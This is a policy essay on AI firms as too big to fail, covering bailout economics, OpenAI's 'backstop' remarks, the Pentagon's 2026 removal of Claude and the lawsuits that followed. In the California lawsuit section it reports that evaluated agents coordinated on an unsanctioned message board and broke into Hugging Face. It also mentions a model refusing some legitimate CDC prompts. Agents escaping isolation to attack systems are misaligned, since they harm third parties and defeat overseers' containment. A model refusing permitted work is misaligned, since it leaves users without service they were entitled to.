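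Lenders who expect a rescue will also fund worse projects. Imagine a data centre that costs $10 billion and has an even chance of being worth $16 billion or $2 billion. On average it is worth $9 billion, so nobody should build it. If the builder borrows the whole cost, lenders who expect no rescue would have to ask for $18 billion back to break even. The data centre could not be worth that much, so they would refuse. If the government guarantees the loan, they will lend. Ignoring interest, the owners then have an even chance of making $6 billion and risk nothing, while taxpayers have an even chance of losing $8 billion.

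Continental's shareholders lost their investment, which gave other banks' shareholders a reason to be careful. But its lenders lost nothing, so other lenders had less reason to check what large banks were doing with their money.

The borrowing that Schiff describes does not prove that lenders are counting on a rescue today, because they may expect AI to make a lot of money. The evidence would be better if an AI company's finances got worse and lenders did not charge it higher interest.

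### The OpenAI "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the US government should "backstop" the company's investments in infrastructure. A guarantee, she said, "can really drop the cost of the financing" and lets a company take on more debt for each dollar of its own, as Egypt Independent quotes her. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied "Exactly", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*

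Friar retracted this the same night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had several leading AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place, Storyboard18 reports. By November 7, officials were saying that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

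Gizmodo set Friar's remark beside one of Altman's, that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort". Altman was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked whether the government would have to insure AI companies as it insures nuclear plants (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Altman thought the government took on that role for anything sufficiently huge, but he did not want it writing OpenAI's insurance policies. He was not asking for money, but a lender who heard this could still reasonably raise its estimate of g.

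OpenAI had also made requests that it did not withdraw. In a letter to the White House on October 27, its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centres. The letter also recommended grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially where China was distorting the market in materials such as copper and electrical steel. Altman's denial is consistent with the letter, because he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. His denial is harder to reconcile with an OpenAI white paper from September. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that the paper advocated federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and OpenAI would be one of the buyers.

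Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House on November 18 that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to step in. Her letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), asked officials to disclose any plans for a backstop. Leicht finds it hard to believe that Friar's remark was a clever test, because OpenAI had been benefiting from an unspoken hope of rescue and the remark forced the government to deny that hope. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the remark an unmistakable trial balloon. The retraction does not settle whether the remark was deliberate, because a failed trial balloon looks much like a blunder.

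### The arguments over a bailout

Leicht thinks a company gains from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout comes. Politicians who fear a stock market crash will hesitate to withdraw support for data centres, and investors will accept risky deals more readily. But Leicht doubts that OpenAI would get a bailout. Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value, whatever their shares are worth. The US rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 for their jobs, and Lockheed in 1971 for its strategic value. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, where presidential elections are rarely close. AI is also unpopular, and a president who rescued an AI company would share the blame.

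Leicht adds that a crash would undermine the claim to strategic value, because voters would ask why something so important had not earned enough money. This is less convincing, because a company can have many satisfied customers and still go bankrupt if it has agreed to buy more computing than their payments will cover. That is easy to imagine for Anthropic, which has $475 billion of computing commitments. Claude would still be as useful to intelligence analysts if Anthropic missed a payment. Lockheed got into financial trouble partly because of a civilian airliner, and Congress guaranteed its loans while the Pentagon still needed its military aircraft.

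Schiff opposes any taxpayer bailout and wants regulators to reduce risk and debt before a crisis. He argues that after 2008, executives kept billions while the average family lost a third of its wealth. But he warns that regional banks and pension funds are exposed to AI, which makes a bailout harder to refuse. He cites Silicon Valley Bank to show how fragile midsize institutions can be. When that bank failed in 2023, regulators protected all its depositors, including those with deposits far above the insured limit, even though it was much smaller than the banks usually called too big to fail.

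The Open Markets Institute has published Scherer's plan for a crash, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Scherer told The Capitol Forum that, unlike banks, technology companies do not lend small businesses the money for wages or hold the deposits people use to pay their bills. Even Nvidia or Alphabet could therefore go through ordinary bankruptcy. Under the plan, if losses spread to banks, the government should keep the banks working without saving their investors. One way is "speed bankruptcy", in which shareholders lose everything overnight and bondholders become the new owners. Utilities that had built power plants for failed data centres could become cooperatives.

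Scherer doubts that AI will ever earn back what companies are spending on it, but this plan does not depend on that. The railways were also a revolutionary technology, as Scherer acknowledges, but their investment bubble still burst.

### Can the service outlive the company?

Scherer's plan protects banks from a crash, but a navy or a hospital that relies on a model also needs the model to keep working. It can keep working even if the company that runs it goes bankrupt. Under Chapter 11, the usual American procedure for large companies, a company can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, and creditors generally cannot seize its property in the meantime. A new owner could also run the company's trained models, which are files, use its chips and hire its staff.

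A buyer would have reason to keep a bankrupt AI company's models running if customers paid more than the models cost to run. Suppose a company collects $30 billion a year in fees, spends $18 billion running its models, and owes $25 billion a year for training and debt. It loses $13 billion a year and goes bankrupt. A buyer who took over the models without the debts, and trained no new models, would make $12 billion a year, so the service would probably survive.

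If running the models cost $36 billion, the buyer would lose $6 billion a year even without the debts. It would have to raise prices by a fifth without losing customers, cut its costs or close. A government that needed six months to find a substitute could let the investors take their losses and cover the shortfall for $3 billion, much less than taking on the company's debts would cost.

Bankruptcy could disrupt service for some customers more than others. A bankrupt company can, with the court's permission, abandon contracts that lose it money, so an agency with a large discount could lose its service while a bank that pays full price keeps it. A classified network also needs engineers with security clearances, and they may leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

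The company also has to file for bankruptcy while it can still pay its computing bills, or the service may stop before a court can help. An industry-wide crash would be worse, because there might be few buyers for the models and the cloud companies that host them might also be short of money.

AI chips become outdated quickly. Scherer estimates that they stay productive for two to three years, perhaps five or six, whereas fibre-optic cable from the dot-com boom lasts for decades. This hurts investors and anyone hoping to reuse a failed company's chips years later, but it matters little to a customer who needs the service to keep running through a year of bankruptcy proceedings.

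### Who would buy what was left

The failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 wiped out more than a hundred American railways and set off a five-year depression, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*. An interview by the journalist Derek Thompson describes further crashes in the early 1880s and the 1890s. Many bankrupt lines kept running, because courts appointed receivers to operate them while the creditors argued. But ownership became more concentrated, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

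Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant AI companies could likewise absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. The large cloud companies are the obvious buyers. The AI Now Institute notes that they earn money whichever developer succeeds, because every developer needs computing. But Schiff notes that their free cash flow is declining, so they might have less to spend than they do now.

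Nandlall (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting in *What will an AI crash look like?* that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. This is compatible with Wheeler's warning, because an infrastructure fund can own a data centre and rent it out, but the models, staff and customers would be worth most to another AI company. Open-weight models are an exception, since they can stay in use without a buyer. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that these models could support new work after a crash, although it predicts that the benefits would spread less widely than after earlier booms.

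Regulators would have an awkward choice if Google, for example, offered to buy a bankrupt rival. The sale would keep the rival's service running, but it would leave one fewer supplier, so the government might have to wait longer the next time it wanted to replace one. Scherer calls such mergers "covert bailouts", borrowing a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. Scherer told The Capitol Forum that regulators let the airlines merge after the 2001 airline bailout proved insufficient, and that passengers ended up with higher prices and fewer choices.

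### Is a promise not to rescue believable?

Governments have good reason to promise never to rescue an AI company, because lenders who believed them would be more careful. But once a company is failing, the loans have already been made, and the government will compare the cost of a rescue with the damage from a collapse. If the collapse looks worse, it has reason to break its promise. The House of Representatives voted down the bank bailout on September 29, 2008, but passed a revised version four days later, after stocks fell sharply.

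Casar's resolution, which 13 House Democrats introduced in October 2026, opposes extra money and exceptional regulatory help for companies that AI losses have pushed towards insolvency. It is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*) and lapses in January 2027 unless the House adopts it first. It may still indicate what the next House will do. Maxine Waters, who co-led it, is likely to chair the committee that oversees banks, according to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026).

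A government can also keep a no-bailout promise in name while helping companies in other ways. When Sacks ruled out a bailout, he offered easier permits and power generation instead. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a permitting bill now before Congress is full of giveaways to the industry. Calling all such help a bailout is too broad, because a faster permit also helps healthy companies and does not repay anyone's loan. A faster permit would be closer to a bailout if officials granted it because one company was about to default.

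If the government owned stakes in AI companies, as Trump has suggested, its promise not to rescue them would be harder to believe, because it would also lose money if they collapsed. Sharma argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that such stakes would weaken market discipline and inflate the bubble further. Taking ownership after a company fails is different, because the old shareholders can lose everything first, as Continental's eventually did.

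A government's promise to let an AI company fail is more believable when the collapse would do less damage. Casar's resolution tries to limit the damage by promising support for the people a crash would harm. The government could go further by finding out which lenders are exposed and arranging in advance who would run a failed company's models and who would pay for the computing. It could then let shareholders and lenders take their losses without cutting off the service. Without those preparations, lenders have good reason to doubt that officials would let an AI company fail if the army was using its models.

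## How hard was it for the Pentagon to replace Claude?

Between February and October 2026, the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems while using it in a war with Iran. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. The removal directly tested premise 2 of the erosion argument, that a state cannot quickly replace an AI company it depends on.

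### How Claude became embedded

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies largely on undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 the company agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

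Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, which gave it a lead of more than a year over its rivals there.

Claude summarized large amounts of classified data inside Palantir's Maven platform. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an autonomous agent. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven helped the military find targets and decide which to strike first during the Iran campaign. If the Pentagon had suddenly lost Claude, the weapons would still have worked, but the people choosing targets would probably have been slower.

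### The dispute

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its commercial one, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

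Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

After US forces raided Venezuela in early January and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said on a podcast in March that he had imagined the software going down, or refusing a request, during the next such operation. He said that when he raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", who realised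 how much they relied on one company with no alternative. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic did not object to how it had used Claude.

On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

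Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Departments that relied on it, such as Defense, had six months to stop. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation shortly after the deadline.

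The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Michael was still emailing Amodei that they were "very close here". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. The lawsuits that followed did not stop the removal. The district court ruled for Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

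### From the order to the last workload

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, and Elon Musk's xAI also gained access. But these deals did not immediately give analysts a working replacement. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

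By April, generals and combatant commanders were also calling small defence AI startups, Stone (2026) reported for Reuters in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

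Michael gave the first detailed progress report on September 10, nine days after the deadline. He told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, including everything in Maven, which had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying the BBC's story, adds that the department had meant to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was in so many systems. The dates suggest a delay closer to five weeks.

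The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Vincent presents it as a share of classified systems, while Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, presents it as a share of the classified AI workload. The two shares could differ greatly if a few systems handled most of the workload. Both articles rely on Michael, so Constantin's does not confirm Vincent's.

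Michael's claim about Maven is more surprising, because Palantir had built so much around Claude that Maven should have been among the hardest systems to convert. If he is right, Maven was converted well before the deadline, and something else caused the delay. That would fit the Korean article's explanation, since even simple conversions take time when there are many of them and each needs its own security approval.

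### Was seven months quick?

Removing Claude took a little over seven months from Trump's order, much less than the 12 to 18 months one contractor's chief executive had expected it would take to certify a replacement in an existing system. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. Most of the seven months therefore went on other things, such as approvals, workflows and people's habits. Kahn described software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

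The seven months also exclude some of the preparation. The search for a replacement had presumably begun before the order, because OpenAI could hardly have negotiated its agreement in the few hours that followed. A government that started looking only on the day it broke with its supplier would need longer.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude far more quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But removing a model is easier than replacing it, and on March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could take its place. The agencies' speed probably means many of them could manage without Claude for a while, as one would expect if some offices depend on it more than others.

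The Pentagon avoided a gap in service by keeping Claude while it prepared alternatives. This approach can affect whether a threat to remove a supplier is credible. The hypothetical agency with no replacement ready would lose $520 million by dropping its supplier immediately, more than the $300 million it would gain from compliance. If the supplier keeps working during the six-month wait, the loss falls to $220 million. The threat is then credible, provided that running both systems at once does not cost too much and the agency can tolerate the old restrictions for another six months.

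A phase-out depends on the old supplier staying until the end. Anthropic had offered to help with the move, and Trump had threatened to punish the company if it didn't help. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Michael had warned in his memo justifying the designation that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government produced no evidence that it could.

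Most customers have less protection than the Pentagon. A business that reaches Claude through Anthropic's servers can lose access in an afternoon, as customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 found in June. A state that wants to be able to phase out a supplier is therefore better off running the model on machines the supplier does not control.

Replacing Claude also hurt companies that sell technology to the government. Their trade associations told the court that members had lost contracts and had their workflows disrupted, and that some would have to re-engineer products to keep their military work. An ordinary change of supplier would have hurt contractors less, because many of these problems arose from Hegseth's announcement, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

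### Is the replacement as good?

A quick replacement is worth less if it does the job badly. Michael said Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He may be right, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, written the memo against it and overseen the search for alternatives, so he had reason to call the change a success.

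The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. A model on a classified network stays the same until the Pentagon approves a new one, and the department had little reason to approve a newer Claude while it was removing the old one. Users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude that was many months out of date.

One official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less enthusiastic about the Pentagon's AI tools. The official pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which does not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Those restrictions apply to any model, so the complaint is little evidence of whether ChatGPT can do Claude's old job on classified networks.

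Kahn, who studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much, worried that it might be slightly worse early in the transition, while staff were still watching for the kinds of mistakes Claude made. Satisfied users might not notice this problem, so comparing how often analysts using each model made mistakes, ideally on the same tasks, would be better evidence of quality than what users say they like.

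### Why dependence led to threats

By Michael's account, once the Pentagon's leadership saw how much it relied on Anthropic, it brought in competitors and put more pressure on the company. The erosion argument predicts the opposite, that officials who depend on a company will go easy on it. Michael said he wanted all the AI companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". In September he called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", and said it would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading model might have changed.

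Dependence can't explain everything the Pentagon did, though. The Pentagon had asked for the "all lawful uses" clause in autumn 2025, before the Venezuela raid and the "whoa moment", and Hegseth's January directive applied to every AI supplier. The district court also concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Fear of relying on one company explains the search for a second supplier well, but it is a weaker explanation for banning Anthropic's products at agencies with no role in national security.

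Hegseth's two threats also implied different things about how replaceable Claude was. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant that the Pentagon needed Claude and would take it on its own terms, largely in line with the rival prediction, while a designation meant that it could do without Claude. He chose the designation but announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months.

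The case is also only a partial test of whether the state can govern such a company, because Anthropic had declined a sale and the Pentagon found suppliers that would accept terms closer to its own. This shows that a large customer can drop a supplier it relies on, which premise 2 denies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a regulator would fine that supplier for an offence.

Few customers could repeat what the Pentagon did. It controls many of its own approvals, and every large AI company would like to have it as a client. It could also choose among several rival models that were close to Claude in quality. Michael said that the leader in AI changes every month, "maybe every week". If Anthropic had been two years ahead of everyone else, the replacement the Pentagon got in seven months would have been much worse than Claude.

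The war complicates the comparison further. It gave officials a reason to hurry, so a peacetime ministry might take longer. But it made mistakes more dangerous and gave commanders a reason to keep the system they knew, which may have slowed the change. We can't tell from one case which effect was larger.

### The model the government still wanted

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were trying to get Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 7, Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. The district court cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies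 use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products a month before.

The administration was still divided in September. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Curi (2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

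The interest in Mythos suggests that premise 2 may be false for work that several models can do, such as summarising intelligence, but true while only one company has a model that can do something new. Officials may have wanted Mythos only because Anthropic charged national security customers nothing for some of this work. But if they wanted it because no other model was as good at finding software flaws, they would have had to wait for another company to catch up, however quickly they could approve a rival.

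## What may a government lawfully do to a supplier it depends on?

The US government has six main ways to act against an AI company. Roughly from mildest to strongest, it can decline to buy from the company, insist on certain contract terms, fine or sue it, exclude it as a supply chain risk, compel it to supply, or seize it. Exclusion is more likely to interrupt the service than compulsion or seizure, because it removes the company's product while the two stronger powers keep the company working.

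### Declining to buy

The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, can decide whom it deals with and on what terms. An agency that lets a contract lapse does not have to show that the supplier did anything wrong. Most federal contracts also let the agency cancel early for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. The service stops only for that agency, which can usually choose the date.

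The Constitution limits this freedom. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county until the commissioners he had criticised ended his contract. In his case, the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers government contractors too. Judges must weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a buyer. At a hearing in Anthropic's case, a government lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be illegal. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the law had already settled that question.

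An agency can also refuse to sign a contract that lacks a particular term, such as the "any lawful use" clause. If the company signs and then breaks the contract, the agency can cancel or sue. But a clause cannot guarantee that a model will do what the agency asks, because developers train restrictions into their models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

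### Fines and lawsuits

The government can fine a company only if the company has broken a law and the proof will stand up in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury before they pay civil penalties. Other agencies may therefore be unable to impose a large fine on their own. A lawsuit over harm can take as long as a fine, but it does not need a law specific to AI. Neither a fine nor a lawsuit interrupts a service unless the court also orders the company to stop doing something.

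California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an attack by the company's AI agents. In July, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

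Under ordinary negligence law, a company is generally liable only for the kind of harm that a careful company would have foreseen. OpenAI could argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate on a break-in. California could reply that a company testing its agents' hacking skills should expect them to break into something. The next company to have such an accident will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

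OpenAI is also one of the suppliers that replaced Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's reliance on OpenAI did not stop California from suing it, perhaps because California would not be harmed if those networks lost a model. This is some evidence against the erosion argument, since it suggests that an authority that does not depend on a company can act against it even while another authority depends on it. But California has only filed a suit, and it has its own reasons to be lenient with AI companies, which employ many Californians and pay taxes there.

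### Two laws on supply chain risk

An exclusion goes further than a refusal to buy because it also stops contractors from using the supplier's products in their government work. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws. A different court reviews exclusions under each law, so the company filed two cases.

Congress passed the older law, now Section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more broadly. Both require the official in charge to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

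The laws define a supply chain risk differently, as shown by comparing Lin's order with *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
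| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not demand it, but the Constitution may | Before the exclusion, unless national security is urgent enough to justify a delay |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2–1 |

### What Judge Lin decided

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled on the Section 3252 designation, President Trump's order to every federal agency, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's announcement. She held that Section 3252 applies to covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. By then the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It relied instead on a loss of "trust", which it blamed largely on Anthropic's public criticism.

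Lin also found that Hegseth skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules require. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, did it instead. His four-page memo was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth should also have told congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any.

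The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

The free speech claim required more proof. A company alleging retaliation has to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin thought the motive was plain from Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and the memo's objection to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

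The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin did not accept this, because Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the supposed danger.

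Lin held that due process required giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it lost the right to compete for government work. An earlier hearing could have corrected the memo's claim that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The government showed no urgency to justify skipping this step.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose its supplier. The government had already appealed her preliminary order of March 26, which blocked the same measures, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

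### What the D.C. Circuit decided

A week after Lin's ruling, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. The court agreed, and on September 25 it upheld the Section 4713 exclusion in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

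The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under Section 4713 without intending harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The trouble at the Centers for Disease Control was presumably one of those occasions. The dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

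Anthropic answered that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority thought this did not address the concern, because the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic trains each of them. That is a fair reply, since a model that never changes soon falls behind. But the Pentagon tests every version before approving it, so it could reject a bad one. The majority's reasoning also applies to every AI developer, because they all shape their models through training.

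The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the need to act quickly justified excluding Anthropic before hearing from it. The Pentagon sent the company its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and refused on June 3 to change its decision. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

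Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it, and here "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers only acts meant to subvert or deceive. According to Bot Mutiny, she wrote that Congress did not intend the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

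The older law says "an adversary", but Congress wrote "any person" in the newer one, which supports the majority. But almost any software update manipulates how a product works, and many updates remove functions. If the law requires no bad motive, an ordinary supplier's main protection is the requirement that the exclusion be necessary, and the majority gave the Pentagon wide discretion on that. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

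On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

### Can both rulings be right?

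The majority's and Lin's readings of the statutes are compatible. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252 because the 2018 law has a broader definition.

The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. It seems odd that only one designation would be a punishment for speech, since Hegseth made both on March 3 and Michael's memo supplied most of the reasoning for each.

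The timing is consistent with both accounts. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused the clause, which fits the majority's account. But the press had been covering the dispute since January, and Amodei had published a long essay that month calling for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, which fits Lin's. The Pentagon's treatment of a company that refused the clause and said nothing in public would be a useful comparison, but Anthropic refused and criticised at the same time.

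The breadth of the February 27 orders is better evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. Banning Claude at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, did nothing to protect military operations. But this evidence concerns the orders Lin reviewed, and it is weaker evidence of the motive for the narrower exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. It is therefore possible that officials wanted to punish Anthropic and would have excluded it from the Pentagon even without that motive.

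For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not revive the government-wide ban or the ban on unrelated business with contractors.

### A supplier's veto and a contractor's risk

The government's best argument is that nobody elected Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argues that it cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument gets stronger as a supplier gets harder to replace, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't look for another model.

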